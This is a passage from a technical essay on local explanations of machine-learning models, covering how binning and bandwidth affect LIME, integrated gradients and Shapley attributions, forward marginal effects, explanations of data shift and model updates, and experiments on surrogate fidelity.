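| Very large | 0 | 4.3 |

A weighted linear fit on the actual values would return a slope of 10 at every bandwidth. The binned surrogate's output is also wrong. At the bandwidth of 0.88, it predicts 3.4 for every input, but f(0.6) is 6.

A feature's coefficient is exactly zero at only one particular bandwidth, and that bandwidth exists only if the middle of the bin lies between the feature's mean and the explained input. For a standard normal feature cut at its quartiles, this condition holds for about 24% of inputs. Nearby bandwidths also give small coefficients, with the wrong sign on one side. Garreau and von Luxburg made the coefficient of x₂ disappear in their ten-feature test by reducing the bandwidth from 1 to 0.53. The coefficient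 of x₁ did not disappear, so the bandwidth was not simply too small for any feature to register.

### One explanation for every cell

*Explaining the Explainer* weights samples by the distance between their actual values and those of the input. LIME's default implementation, which *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* analyses, counts bins instead. A sample gets the weight

exp(−k / 2ν²)

where k is the number of features whose bin differs from that of the explained input. Two values just either side of an edge therefore count as different, while two values at opposite ends of a bin count as identical.

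Under these weights, the exact values of the explained input don't affect the fit, because the samples, the weights and the ones and zeros depend only on its bins. Two inputs that share a bin in every feature therefore have the same expected explanation. Ten features with four bins each give 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations of bins, or cells. Garreau and von Luxburg explained two inputs from the same cell for a model of wine quality, and the explanations differed only by sampling noise. Since the surrogate predicts one value for the whole cell, it can't match f throughout the cell unless f is constant there. The explanation therefore isn't guaranteed to add up exactly to f(x), a property Lundberg and Lee required of Kernel SHAP.

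Sharing one fit among all the inputs in a cell is possible in principle, but it would reduce the number of fits only slightly because few inputs share a cell. Sokol and Flach (2024), in *Interpretable representations in explainable AI*, counted the occupied cells in several datasets. The 506 rows of the Boston housing data occupied 441 cells, and the 442 patients in a diabetes dataset occupied 428.

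For a linear f, the default weights give

βⱼ = bⱼ × (average of feature j in the input's bin − mean of its averages in the other bins)

The coefficients no longer depend on the bandwidth, so changing it can't make one vanish. The weights seem to explain the difference from Garreau and von Luxburg's earlier result better than the earlier sampling assumptions, which they suspect are the main cause. For any one feature, the default rule reduces the weight of all samples outside the bin by the same factor, which leaves their average unchanged under any sampling distribution.

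The number of bins can still reduce a coefficient to zero. Suppose a feature's values are spread evenly from −10 to 10 and the input lies slightly above zero. With four bins, the bin averages are −7.5, −2.5, 2.5 and 7.5, and the coefficient is 3.33 times the slope. With five bins, the averages are −8, −4, 0, 4 and 8. The input is now in the middle bin, whose average of 0 equals the mean of the other four averages, so the coefficient is zero. When Garreau and von Luxburg made this change for a linear model with ten features, all ten coefficients fell to nearly zero.

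For a non-linear f, the bandwidth matters again. On the wine data, one coefficient changed sign as the bandwidth increased. Garreau and von Luxburg recommend large bandwidths to avoid the range where coefficients shrink towards zero and behave erratically. They consider LIME's default satisfactory.

Counting bins also makes the fit less local. In another test, f was a regression tree on two features whose output was high in one small area and flat elsewhere. Inputs far from this area still got a large coefficient for x₁ if they shared its x₁ bin, because samples from the high area raised that bin's average. The coefficient correctly shows that this range of x₁ goes with higher outputs on average, but f does not change around the explained input. The effect is weaker with many features, because a distant input is less likely to share bins with the high area.

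### Are bins easier to read?

People usually bin features to make explanations easier to read. Sokol and Flach give the example of a food label, where "high sugar content" is closer to how people think than "70 g of sugar per 100 g". A range is also easier to act on if a decision already depends on one, as with an age limit.

Quartiles don't necessarily produce ranges of this kind. They follow the distribution of the data, so a quarter of the products fall in the top sugar bin even if every product contains little sugar. The bin edges also may not match the values at which f changes. When the explained product is in one of the middle bins, the surrogate treats a sugar-free product and pure sugar alike, since both are outside that bin. Sokol and Flach argue for readable ranges but leave user studies to future work.

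Binning loses nothing if f is constant within each bin and the reader only wants to know how outputs in one range compare with outputs elsewhere. A decision tree that splits at the quartiles would meet the first condition. But the explanation doesn't show what a higher or lower value would do, however readable the ranges are.

### Switching binning off, or using finer bins

LIME's documentation lists a setting that switches binning off, and others that cut each feature into ten bins or place the cuts by entropy. The R package iml does not bin at all. The problems described above therefore come from a default setting, and other local surrogates need not have them. However, Sokol and Flach observe that researchers often reuse defaults without considering whether they suit the task.

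Without bins, the coefficient is a slope again. The surrogate's prediction changes at the same rate within a former bin as across its edges, and the sign gives the direction of change. But the surrogate is still a first-order explanation, and the user still has to choose a bandwidth. Switching binning off can also change the sampling method. The R version of LIME, which tidymodels distributes, then samples by default from a smoothed estimate of the data's distribution.

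Finer bins might look like a compromise. Garreau and von Luxburg recommend them to anyone who thinks the exact value of an input matters, and mention no binning at all as the limiting case. Their own formula, however, shows that the two lead to different quantities. With p bins, it becomes

βⱼ = bⱼ · p/(p − 1) · (average in the input's bin − mean of all p bin averages)

As p grows, the first average approaches xⱼ and the second approaches the feature's mean, so βⱼ approaches bⱼ(xⱼ − mean of feature j). For a linear f, this is the feature's Kernel SHAP attribution. It measures how much the feature raises or lowers the output relative to its mean value, so it is zero when the feature is at its mean, however steep f is. An unbinned surrogate returns the slope, bⱼ. Finer bins reduce the loss of movement inside a bin and the jumps at the edges, but they never recover the slope.

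Finer bins also need more samples. If LIME draws 5,000 samples, about 1,250 share the input's bin when a feature has four bins, and about 500 when it has ten. Ten features with ten bins each would form ten billion cells, far more than 5,000 samples could cover.

Sokol and Flach add that more than three bins per feature may bring no benefit, because the surrogate merges every bin that doesn't contain the input. The bin edges around the input therefore matter most. In their analysis of the least-squares fit, the coefficients depend on the average outputs in the merged groups and on how many samples each group contains, so someone who controls the samples could alter the explanation without changing f or the bins.

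### Letting a decision tree choose the cuts

Sokol and Flach propose learning the bin edges with a decision tree. A tree splits the input space where the model's outputs differ most, and gives each final region, or leaf, its own value. Using the tree itself as the surrogate also avoids merging all the other bins into a single zero, and lets the effect of one feature depend on another. They write that they know of no earlier explanation method that places bin edges according to the model's outputs. The LIME package comes close, because its binning code accepts class labels.

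They compared trees with quartile bins on four datasets: wine types, breast cancer diagnoses, Boston house prices and diabetes progression. They measured how similar the target values were within each region, using an impurity score for the two classification tasks and the mean squared error for the other two. They built both kinds of region for the whole dataset and separately around each input, using only points whose distance from that input was within 30% of the largest distance between any two points.

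Trees reached similar purity with far fewer regions. On the whole housing dataset, a tree needed 80 leaves to exceed the purity of the 441 occupied quartile cells. For diabetes, it needed 224 leaves, compared with 428 cells. When regions were built around each input, trees needed 64 leaves compared with 337 cells for housing, and 112 compared with 245 for diabetes.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. Sokol and Flach used the datasets' true target values in the experiment instead of a black-box model's outputs. They argue that this does not affect the comparison, but true values contain noise that a model's outputs may lack. They also scored the trees on the data they had used to fit them. A tree with 224 leaves for 442 patients has about two patients per leaf, so it can get a low error by memorising the data. The quartile cells have the same flaw more severely, since a cell with one patient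 has no error. The housing result is more convincing, with about six rows per leaf, but it doesn't show that the regions would suit new inputs.

How much a tree helps also depends on the shape of f. If f is itself a tree or a forest, its output changes in steps, and a surrogate tree can place its cuts at the largest ones. If f is smooth, each leaf still predicts a constant and misses any change in f within it. For f(x) = x² with x between 0 and 4, the output ranges from 0 to 16, and a constant can stay within 0.125 of f only while f changes by no more than 0.25. A tree would therefore need 64 leaves to match the accuracy of the four straight lines in the previous section.

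## Explaining why an output changed

People often want to know why an output changed, but a local linear explanation describes f around only one input and does not directly show this. A loan applicant may ask why her score is lower than her neighbour's, where f is the same but the two inputs differ. A bank may ask why its model approves more loans this year although nobody has altered it, where the distribution of inputs has shifted. If the bank then installs a new version of the model, it may ask why the same applicants get different outputs.

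### From (1, 1) to (3, 3)

Let f(x, z) = xz, and suppose the input changes from (1, 1) to (3, 3). The output rises from 1 to 9, a change of 8. At (1, 1), the gradient and a linear fit without bins on a square window around that point both give each feature a slope of 1. Each feature rises by 2, so these slopes predict a change of 2 + 2 = 4. At (3, 3), each slope is 3, so the predicted change is 6 + 6 = 12.

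More samples would not correct either prediction. If x rises by a and z rises by b, then

(x + a)(z + b) − xz = za + xb + ab

The linear explanation contains only za and xb, so it omits the interaction term ab. Here ab is 2 × 2 = 4, which equals the shortfall at (1, 1). Looking back from (3, 3), a and b are both −2, so the linear terms give a fall of 12, and the interaction of +4 reduces it to the true fall of 8.

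Refitting along the way brings the predicted total closer to the actual change of 8. Four steps of 0.5 in each feature start at (1, 1), (1.5, 1.5), (2, 2) and (2.5, 2.5). The fits at these points predict changes of 1, 1.5, 2 and 2.5, which add up to 7. Each fit still omits an interaction of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. With n equal steps, the total falls short by 4/n, so 40 steps would give 7.9.

A single fit at the midpoint between the two inputs does better than any of these. At (2, 2) both slopes are 2, which gives exactly 8. The midpoint fit is exact for every function whose terms go no higher than second order, because the slope along the line between the inputs then changes at a constant rate. It fails for x³, which rises by 8 between 0 and 2, although the slope at the midpoint gives 6. It also requires knowing both inputs before fitting.

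### How the path affects each feature's share

Adding steps corrects the total, but each feature's share of it can still depend on the order in which the features change. Suppose that x rises first, while z is still 1. The slope for x is 1, so x contributes 2. When z then rises, x is 3, so the slope for z is 3 and z contributes 6. If z rises first instead, z contributes 2 and x contributes 6.

| Path from (1, 1) to (3, 3) | Contribution of x | Contribution of z | Total |
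|---|---|---|---|
| x first, then z | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| z first, then x | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| Both together | 4 | 4 | 8 |

Every slope along these paths is correct at the point where it applies. If one applicant's income rose in March and her debts fell in June, the order of those changes determines a path, but there is no such order when comparing two different applicants.

Integrated gradients, a method that Sundararajan and colleagues published in 2017, always uses the straight line from a baseline input b to the input x. The attribution of feature j is

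φⱼ = (xⱼ − bⱼ) · ∫₀¹ ∂ⱼf(b + α(x − b)) dα

where ∂ⱼf is the slope of f with respect to feature j. In the example, the slope for x grows from 1 to 3 along the line and averages 2. Multiplied by the change of 2, this gives 4, and z gets the same. The attributions always add up to the exact change in output, apart from the error in approximating the integral.

The baseline is usually a conventional input, such as an all-black image. *RbX* (Lemhadri, Li and Hastie, 2022) points out that the attributions depend on the baseline, but many prediction problems have no canonical one. Comparing two actual inputs avoids this problem, because one of them can serve as the baseline.

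Shapley values instead average each feature's contribution over every order in which the features could change. For xz they agree with integrated gradients, since the average of 2 and 6 is 4. For xz² between (0, 0) and (1, 1), integrated gradients attributes one third of the change to x and two thirds to z, while Shapley values attribute half to each. Both divisions add up to 1, and nothing in f makes one of them correct, so how to divide the interaction between x and z is a matter of convention.

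Computing the integral also takes many gradients. Someone who can only query f must estimate each gradient with one query at the point and another for each feature, so 20 points on the line and 20 features require about 420 queries.

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Model Interpretability with Local Attribution over Global Exploration*, object that the points on the line may be unlike any real input. For example, the point halfway between the input [6, 8, 6, 10] and a baseline of zeros is [3, 4, 3, 5]. The model may never encounter this point in use, so the gradient there may mean little. They propose collecting gradients only close to the input and excluding any point where the model's decision changes. This suits an explanation of one output, but it cannot explain why one applicant got a loan and another did not, because every path between them crosses a change of decision.

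### Measuring the whole step

Scholbeck, Casalicchio and colleagues (2022), in *Marginal Effects for Non-Linear Prediction Functions*, recommend measuring the change directly. The user chooses a step h, which can involve several features, and computes the forward marginal effect:

f(x + h) − f(x)

For the function xz and the step (2, 2), two queries give the exact change in output, 8. The method does not divide this change between x and z.

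Scholbeck and colleagues argue for abandoning derivatives for this purpose, because people tend to interpret a derivative as the effect of a one-unit change anyway. Decision trees are an extreme case because their derivative is zero at almost every input, whereas a step that crosses a split shows the jump in output. Unlike LIME, a forward marginal effect uses no random samples or bandwidth, so repeating the calculation gives the same result. The user has to choose a step, but "one more year of age" is easier to understand than a kernel width.

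The drawback is that comparing two outputs doesn't show how the output changes between them. In one of Scholbeck and colleagues' simulations, f(x) is 5 · sin(2x) when x is positive. A step from 1 to 3 lowers the output by 5.9, but a step from 1 to 2 lowers it by 8.3, because the output falls below its value at 3 before rising again.

They therefore supplement the effect with a non-linearity measure. Let f(t) be the output after a fraction t of the step, s(t) the straight line between the first and last outputs, and f̄ the average output along the way. Then

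NLM = 1 − ∫₀¹ (f(t) − s(t))² dt / ∫₀¹ (f(t) − f̄)² dt

A value of 1 means that the output changes in a straight line, and a negative value means that the line fits worse than a constant. For x² between −1 and 1, the forward marginal effect is zero, but the measure is −5, which indicates that the zero effect does not mean x has no influence.

For the step from (1, 1) to (3, 3), the output is (1 + 2t)², the line is 1 + 8t, and the measure is 0.90. Scholbeck and colleagues mention 0.9 as a possible threshold for an approximately linear effect, yet the linear explanation at (1, 1) predicts only half of the change. This can happen because the measure evaluates the line between the endpoints, whereas a local explanation uses the slope at the start. A high value therefore does not show that the local slope is accurate over the whole step. Even the line between the endpoints is fairly inaccurate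 halfway, where it implies a rise of 4 and the actual rise is 3.

Long steps can also move an input outside the training data. Scholbeck and colleagues trained a random forest on a quadratic relationship with x between −5 and 5. With a step of 1, the effects became irregular for inputs above 4 because those steps ended outside the training range. They advise shortening such steps. A local slope avoids this risk as long as its neighbourhood stays within the data.

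Averaging effects over many inputs can hide how much the effects differ. For Boston house prices, adding one room raised the predicted median value by $5,430 on average, with a standard deviation equal to 68% of that average. In one group of 113 districts, the average was $6,790 and the standard deviation was 31% of it. Scholbeck and colleagues used a decision tree to find such groups, so that each average covers inputs with similar effects. *fmeffects* (2023) provides the method as an R package that needs only a trained model and a dataset.

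### Adding second-order terms

Another remedy is to report the interaction as an effect of its own. For xz, four queries isolate it:

f(3, 3) − f(3, 1) − f(1, 3) + f(1, 1) = 9 − 3 − 3 + 1 = 4

The explanation then has three parts. Raising x alone adds 2, raising z alone adds 2, and raising both adds a further 4. These figures depend on the starting point but not on a path.

The drawback of a full second-order explanation is the number of terms. With 20 features, it has 20 slopes, 20 curvature terms and 190 terms for pairs of features. For an image of 784 pixels, the second-order terms alone number 307,720. A reader could use only a small selection of these, and finding the ones that matter takes further queries.

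An explanation that leaves out interactions can miss a feature's influence completely. Lemhadri and colleagues consider x₁x₂ at the point (0, 0), where both slopes are zero and changing either feature alone never changes the output. A linear explanation there would predict no change for a move to (3, 3), although the output rises by 9. Their method, RbX, searches in many directions to approximate the region in which the output stays close to its starting value. With a tolerance of 0.5, this region is a diamond that extends about 1.4 from the centre along each axis. The diamond correctly shows that both features matter, but 1.4 is not how far one feature must move to take the output beyond the tolerance, because changing one feature alone has no effect on the output.

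Second-order terms based on derivatives also describe f only near one point. For the exponential function in the Cox example, a second-order approximation at zero gives 8.5 at x = 3, less than half the true value. The class scores of a ReLU network have no curvature between kinks, so a second-order expansion usually adds nothing. Finite differences over a larger step would detect the bend. A formula fitted to f over the whole input space can also supply second-order terms.

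### What attributions cannot show about nearby changes

Integrated gradients and Shapley values account for the whole difference between an output and its baseline. Many people also use them to infer what would happen if a feature changed slightly. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that this inference can be no better than guessing.

Their theorem covers every attribution method that is both complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to f(x) minus the average output over the baseline distribution. It is linear, in their sense, if it treats each feature separately whenever f is a sum of one-feature functions. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties. The theorem does not cover the gradient, SmoothGrad or LIME.

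Three single-feature models illustrate this. Each explanation is for x = 2 with a baseline of 0, so by completeness the attribution must equal f(2) − f(0).

| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 1 | Output at 2 | Slope at 2 | Attribution at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 1.5 | 1 | −0.5 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

Each model is linear between these points and keeps its final slope beyond 2. Models A and B have the same positive attribution, but raising x increases the output of A and lowers that of B. Models A and C behave identically around x = 2, yet C has an attribution of zero. An attribution can therefore be positive when raising the feature lowers the output, or zero when the output depends on the feature.

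The general proof uses the same idea. It takes any two behaviours near x, such as rising and falling, and extends each away from x so that the two resulting models give the feature the same attribution. Both models depend only on that feature, so completeness and linearity fix its attribution, whichever method computes it. The proof requires the baseline distribution to include values outside the neighbourhood of x, and the class of possible models to include simple piecewise linear functions. ReLU networks of reasonable size meet the second condition.

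Now consider any rule that uses the attribution to decide whether f is rising or falling. Its sensitivity and specificity are its lowest probabilities of a correct answer among models of each kind. According to the theorem,

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

Tossing a coin achieves 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so no rule based on the attribution can beat it by this standard.

The theorem matters for decisions that depend on what would change an output. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on patient survival. The theorem shows that the Shapley values alone could not guarantee this conclusion, though it does not show that the conclusion was false.

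This standard is demanding because a rule must work for every model in the class, including contrived ones, so Bilodeau and colleagues also consider an average over models of the form axⁿ − x, where a is random. Here, under certain conditions on the baseline, the sign of the attribution at x = 1 disagrees with the sign of the slope for between 25% and 50% of models, which is a high error rate but still better than chance.

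They also ran experiments with neural networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. For each dataset they trained ten networks and explained 20 test inputs. They then moved one feature by up to 10% of its range in either direction and recorded the outputs. The two tasks were to tell whether raising or lowering the feature gave the higher average output, and to identify the features that most influenced the output.

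SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every test. On tabular data, gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better, but also failed in many cases. On images, no method did much better than chance. The version of LIME in this experiment fitted a line to actual feature values, without the default bins, so its better results do not apply to the binned version.

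SHAP and integrated gradients may have done poorly partly because of how Bilodeau and colleagues read the attributions. In the direction task, they compared each attribution with a threshold and ignored whether the feature was above or below its baseline. Even in a linear model, a feature with a positive slope gets a negative SHAP attribution whenever it is below its mean. Dividing the attribution by the feature's difference from its mean would recover the slope. The threshold rule resembles how people use attributions in practice, and the theorem rules out any better rule for flexible models in the worst case. But the experiment does not show how much a more careful reader could learn about nearly linear networks from their attributions.

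The attributions still account for the difference from the baseline. For xz with (1, 1) as the baseline, the attributions of 4 and 4 add up to the change of 8. Explaining the change between (3, 3) and (3.1, 3) requires other information.

### Why direct queries can do better

A local slope gives some of that information. Bilodeau and colleagues show that the gradient can distinguish a flat feature from an influential one if the change is small enough. The size limit depends on the model, as the rippled function 2x + 0.001 · sin(10,000x) illustrates.

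Computing f(x + h) shows whether the output would rise at x + h, without relying on a slope. Checking every change up to a given size is harder, because f could have a narrow spike between two queries. A known limit on how fast the output can change rules out such a spike.

Suppose the output cannot change faster than the feature, and we want to know whether raising the feature by up to 0.05 ever changes the output by at least 0.01. If it does, the output must differ from its starting value over a range of feature values at least 0.01 long. One query at the starting point and five more above it, at intervals of 0.01, are certain to find such a difference.

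The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 random queries have a more than 90% chance of detecting a combined influence of this size from ten features, and never raise a false alarm if the features have no effect. Knowing the limit on f does not help SHAP or integrated gradients, because the theorem still holds for piecewise linear models within that limit. Queries have the advantage of testing the range of inputs in question, whereas a complete attribution also depends on outputs far outside it. But they require access to the model, and 20,000 queries for one input would be too many for a slow model.

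### When the data shift

A model's average output can change when its inputs change, even if the model f stays the same. *SHAPSHIFT* (Bewley, Amoukou and colleagues, 2026) explains such shifts through changes in the size of subgroups.

A hypothetical model approves 20% of unemployed applicants, 50% of employed applicants with low incomes, and 90% of other employed applicants. Last year half the applicants had jobs, and 60% of those had low incomes. This year 70% have jobs, and 40% of those have low incomes, so the approval rate rises from 43% to 57.8%.

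Changing only the employment rate would have raised approvals by 9.2 percentage points, and changing only the share with low incomes would have raised them by 4. The remaining 1.6 points come from the interaction between the two changes, as with x and z. ShapShift uses Shapley values to split these 1.6 points equally, so it attributes 10 points to employment and 4.8 to income.

The subgroups come from a decision tree. If f is itself a tree, its splits account for the whole shift. For other black-box models, ShapShift grows a surrogate tree whose leaves are regions of the input space. The average output of f within a leaf may differ between the old and new data, because the tree does not capture everything that affects f. ShapShift treats all these differences as one more factor and reports its share of the shift as the "unexplained" term.

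An ordinary surrogate tree groups inputs with similar outputs. To keep the unexplained term small, ShapShift instead chooses splits that keep the average output within each leaf as similar as possible between the old and new data, giving larger leaves more weight. Outputs within a leaf may still differ widely, so the tree can explain a shift in the average without explaining any single decision well.

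Bewley and colleagues tested both ways of growing trees on HELOC, a dataset on home-equity loan repayment. They created a shift by splitting clients at the median risk score, using the low-risk half as the old data and the high-risk half as the new, and removed the score before training a neural network. Their method left less of the shift unexplained at every tree size, but the advantage was moderate. It was far larger on a diabetes dataset, where their ten-leaf tree left 8.1% of the shift unexplained, compared with 73% for an ordinary surrogate tree.

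A larger test used 250 shifts between US states and years in census data. With only eight leaves per tree, the unexplained share averaged below 6% for every type of model, including neural networks with one hidden layer, though it was much higher for some individual shifts. Bewley and colleagues also adjusted the data to match one changed proportion at a time and compared the effect on the average output with the attribution for that proportion. The median correlation exceeded 0.998.

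This is strong evidence that a few regions can account for many shifts in an average. It does not establish that f uses the features the tree splits on, since a surrogate may split on a feature that only correlates with one that f uses, as Bewley and colleagues acknowledge. The method also does not explain why a subgroup grew.

Local explanations can also help detect a shift. In *Explanation Shift*, Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues (2023) compute Shapley values for held-out data and for new data, and train a classifier to tell the two sets apart. If the classifier does no better than chance, they conclude that the features interact with the model as before.

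One experiment used a model trained on the product of two independent features and applied it to data in which the features had a correlation of 0.2. With 50,000 samples from each distribution, separate tests on the two features found no difference, while tests on their Shapley values found an overwhelming one. Comparing average outputs would also have revealed the shift, because the average product rises from 0 to 0.2.

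Mougan and colleagues give another example, with f = x₁ + x₂. At first x₁ lies between 0 and 1 and x₂ between 1 and 2, and then the two ranges are swapped. The outputs have the same distribution as before, so comparing them would miss the shift, but the Shapley values change. Tests on the separate features would also find this shift. Comparing Shapley values detects the shift in both examples, but it requires an explanation for every input. It also does not show how much each feature contributed to a change in the average output, which is the question ShapShift addresses.

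### When the model changes

A bank that replaces its model might compare explanations from the old and new versions. Bilodeau and colleagues do not discuss updates, but their pairs of models show why this comparison can mislead. Suppose model A in the table above is the old version. If model B replaces it, the attribution at x = 2 is still 1, although raising x now lowers the output. If model C replaces it, the attribution falls from 1 to 0, although nothing has changed around x = 2. With these methods, comparing explanations does not establish whether two versions behave alike near an input.

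Subtracting one explanation from the other does have a precise meaning for some methods. Let

d(x) = f_new(x) − f_old(x)

Shapley values and integrated gradients for d equal the new attributions minus the old ones if both use the same baseline. The same holds for LIME's least-squares fit if both versions receive the same samples and the surrogates use the same features. By default, LIME draws fresh samples and selects features for each fit, so sampling noise and feature selection also affect the difference between two explanations. Even without those problems, the difference is a local explanation of d, with the same limits as any other local explanation.

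Retraining can also change an explanation while leaving nearly every output the same. If x and z are almost equal throughout the data, the models 2x and 2z give almost the same outputs, but the first uses only x and the second only z. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete at once when the features are collinear (strongly related, like x and z). A new ranking may therefore reflect an arbitrary choice during training, although that choice still affects the output for inputs in which x and z differ.

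Querying both versions on the same inputs is simpler. For 10,000 applicants, 20,000 queries give every value of d exactly, while LIME explanations of both versions with 5,000 samples each would take 100 million. A surrogate tree fitted to d could then describe the groups most affected by the update. To compare the effect of a particular change in the features, the bank can compute the same forward marginal effect for both versions. Scholbeck and colleagues note that Mize and colleagues published a framework in 2019 for testing whether marginal effects differ between models.

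The model and the data often change together. Suppose the old version approves 43% of last year's applicants and 57.8% of this year's, while the new version would approve 45% and 65%. Approvals have risen by 22 percentage points. If we count the change in data first, it accounts for 14.8 points and the update for 7.2. If we count the update first, it accounts for 2 points and the data for 20. The 5.2-point difference between the two orders is again an interaction, because the update has a larger effect on this year's applicants. Reporting all four approval rates shows the interaction without requiring a choice of order.

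## Experiments on how far a local explanation reaches

Calculating the reach of a linear fit from the curvature bound requires knowing how sharply f bends, which is usually unknown for a trained model. Researchers therefore measure the reach by experiment, either by varying the size of the neighbourhood and checking the fit, or by explaining nearby inputs and comparing the explanations.

### Missing the nearest decision boundary

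A classifier's decision boundary separates the inputs that get one label from those that get another. A local surrogate should reproduce the part of the boundary nearest to the explained input. Laugel, Renard and colleagues (2018) tested whether LIME does so in *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretablity*. They trained a random forest on 1,000 points that form two interlocking half-moons, and explained three points in different places. The boundaries of LIME's three surrogates had similar slopes, although the forest's boundary ran in a different direction near each point. The surrogates looked more like approximations of the whole boundary than of its nearest part.

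The likely cause is that LIME samples across the whole dataset and relies on weights to make the fit local. Binning does not seem responsible, because a surrogate with binned features could not produce the sloping straight boundaries in this test.

Laugel and colleagues drew a ball around each explained input, sampled points evenly inside it, and compared the surrogate's outputs with the forest's labels. They measured agreement by AUC, which is 1 if the surrogate ranks every point of one class above every point of the other, and 0.5 if it does no better than chance. LIME scored worse in small balls than in large ones, whereas a local method should do the opposite.

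Their alternative method searches outward from the input until the label changes, then samples around that boundary point. They compared it with LIME at its default bandwidth and at a narrower one tuned for each dataset. The average scores were as follows.

| Dataset | LIME, default bandwidth | LIME, tuned bandwidth | Sampling at the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-moons | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
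| Breast cancer | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Credit card default | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Online news | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Tennis matches | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.98 |

A narrower bandwidth was nearly enough on the half-moons but barely helped on the four real datasets, where sampling at the boundary scored 0.09 to 0.15 higher. However, all the black-box models were random forests, and the score is meaningless for a ball too small to reach the boundary. The method also can't explain a model that predicts a quantity, because such a model has no decision boundary.

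A newer test on neural networks had a similar result. *ExpProof* (2025) compares standard LIME with BorderLIME, a variant that, as its name suggests, builds the fit around the decision boundary. With 5,000 samples per explanation, BorderLIME consistently had higher fidelity.

### Coverage against fidelity

A smaller neighbourhood makes f easier to fit, but the explanation then applies to fewer inputs. In *Understanding surrogate explanations*, Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues (2021) treat coverage as a third property to weigh against fidelity and complexity. Of two equally accurate and equally simple surrogates, they prefer the one with more coverage, because a reader can apply it more widely.

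The experiments measured coverage by the radius of the ball from which samples were drawn. Radius doesn't measure the share of inputs for which an explanation holds, because a ball of a given radius may contain half the data in a dense region and almost none in a sparse one.

In their first experiment, the black-box model was a neural network trained on half-moons. They chose one point and, for each of four radii, drew 2,000 samples from a ball around it and fitted a logistic regression. The surrogate matched the network's predictions more often as the ball shrank, though the match rate was almost the same for the two smallest balls. The coefficient of the first feature was positive for the largest ball and negative for the smaller ones.

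Poyiadzi and colleagues fitted 500 surrogates at each radius, each to a fresh set of 200 samples. The average coefficient also changed sign as the radius grew, so chance does not explain the change. Both signs can be correct, because one describes the overall trend and the other describes the trend close to the point. But someone who sees only one explanation has no reason to suspect the other, so Poyiadzi and colleagues suggest letting users explore a range of radii.

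The same trade-off appeared with other surrogates. Decision trees fitted to a network's outputs on circular data needed fewer splits in smaller balls. On a diabetes dataset, sparse logistic regressions tended to become more accurate and need fewer features as the radius shrank. These experiments explain single points, mostly in datasets with two features. They illustrate the trade-off but do not show how quickly fidelity falls with distance in a typical model.

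A more flexible surrogate can improve fidelity without a smaller neighbourhood, but it is more complex. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) replaces LIME's linear model with regression splines, which can bend at points learned from the samples. At LIME's default bandwidth, this method had lower error than LIME on diabetes and wine data for all three types of classifier tested. The method also samples differently from LIME, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from the splines.

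### Why one neighbourhood size does not suit every input

A single bandwidth can be too wide where f bends sharply and needlessly narrow where f is almost straight. Anwar, Griffiths and colleagues (2024) tested this in *MASALA* on boosted decision trees that predicted the remaining life of aircraft engines and a recurrent neural network that predicted the air temperature at Heathrow Airport.

They explained 20 inputs per model with LIME and with CHILLI, a variant of LIME whose samples follow the distribution of the training data. For each input, they recorded the gap between the surrogate's and the model's outputs at that input. On the engine data, the CHILLI bandwidth that gave the smallest gap varied from input to input.

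Their own method, MASALA, plots the model's outputs against each feature in turn and divides the feature's range into stretches where the trend is roughly straight. It then fits a linear surrogate to the training points that fall in the same stretch as the explained input on every feature, so it needs no bandwidth. Inputs that share all their stretches therefore get the same surrogate.

The table gives the average gap for the narrowest and widest settings. Consistency measures how closely ten repeated explanations of the same input agree, where 1 means they are identical.

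| Method and bandwidth | Gap, engines | Consistency, engines | Gap, temperature | Consistency, temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, 0.1 | 70.84 | 0.84 | 0.00 | 0.54 |
| LIME, 1.0 | 66.95 | 0.73 | 4.66 | 0.94 |
| CHILLI, 0.01 | 67.21 | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.90 |
| CHILLI, 1.0 | 60.53 | 0.89 | 1.09 | 0.97 |
| MASALA | 35.94 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Wide neighbourhoods gave smaller gaps on the engine dataset, but narrow ones did on the temperature dataset, where their gaps were also smaller than MASALA's. MASALA is perfectly consistent by design because it draws no random samples.

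These gaps are weak evidence about how far an explanation reaches, because Anwar and colleagues measured them only at the explained input. A flat line through f(x) would have a gap of zero and still give every feature the wrong slope. MASALA's way of dividing features may also miss interactions. For example, if the function is xz and z is spread evenly around zero, a plot of outputs against x shows no average trend, although x has a strong effect for most values of z.

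Choosing a bandwidth for each input separately, as Stadler and colleagues did for Green LIME, is possible but expensive.

### Repeated runs and neighbouring inputs

Two explanations can differ because LIME drew different samples, or because f behaves differently at the two inputs. For example, suppose f(x) = x² and we fit a line, without bins, to 100 random points between 0 and 2. The slope will be close to 2, with a standard deviation of about 0.065 across repeated runs. With 10,000 points, the standard deviation falls to 0.0065. Moving the centre of the interval from 1 to 1.1 raises the slope to about 2.2, and this difference of 0.2 remains however many points we draw.

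Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021), in *S-LIME*, studied how LIME's explanations vary between runs. They trained a forest of 500 trees on breast cancer data with 30 features, then ran LIME 100 times on one case to find the five most important features, using 1,000 samples each time. Only three features appeared in every run.

Their remedy, S-LIME, keeps drawing samples until the choice of features is statistically secure. Whenever LIME is about to select a feature, S-LIME tests whether the leading candidate is really ahead of the runner-up or only appears so by chance. If n samples are too few, it estimates the number required as

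n′ = n · (z_α / z_p)²

Here z_α is the cutoff of the normal distribution for the confidence the user requires, and z_p is the cutoff for the confidence reached so far. If 1,000 samples give 80% confidence and the user wants 95%, the formula gives 1,000 · (1.64 / 0.84)², or about 3,800 samples.

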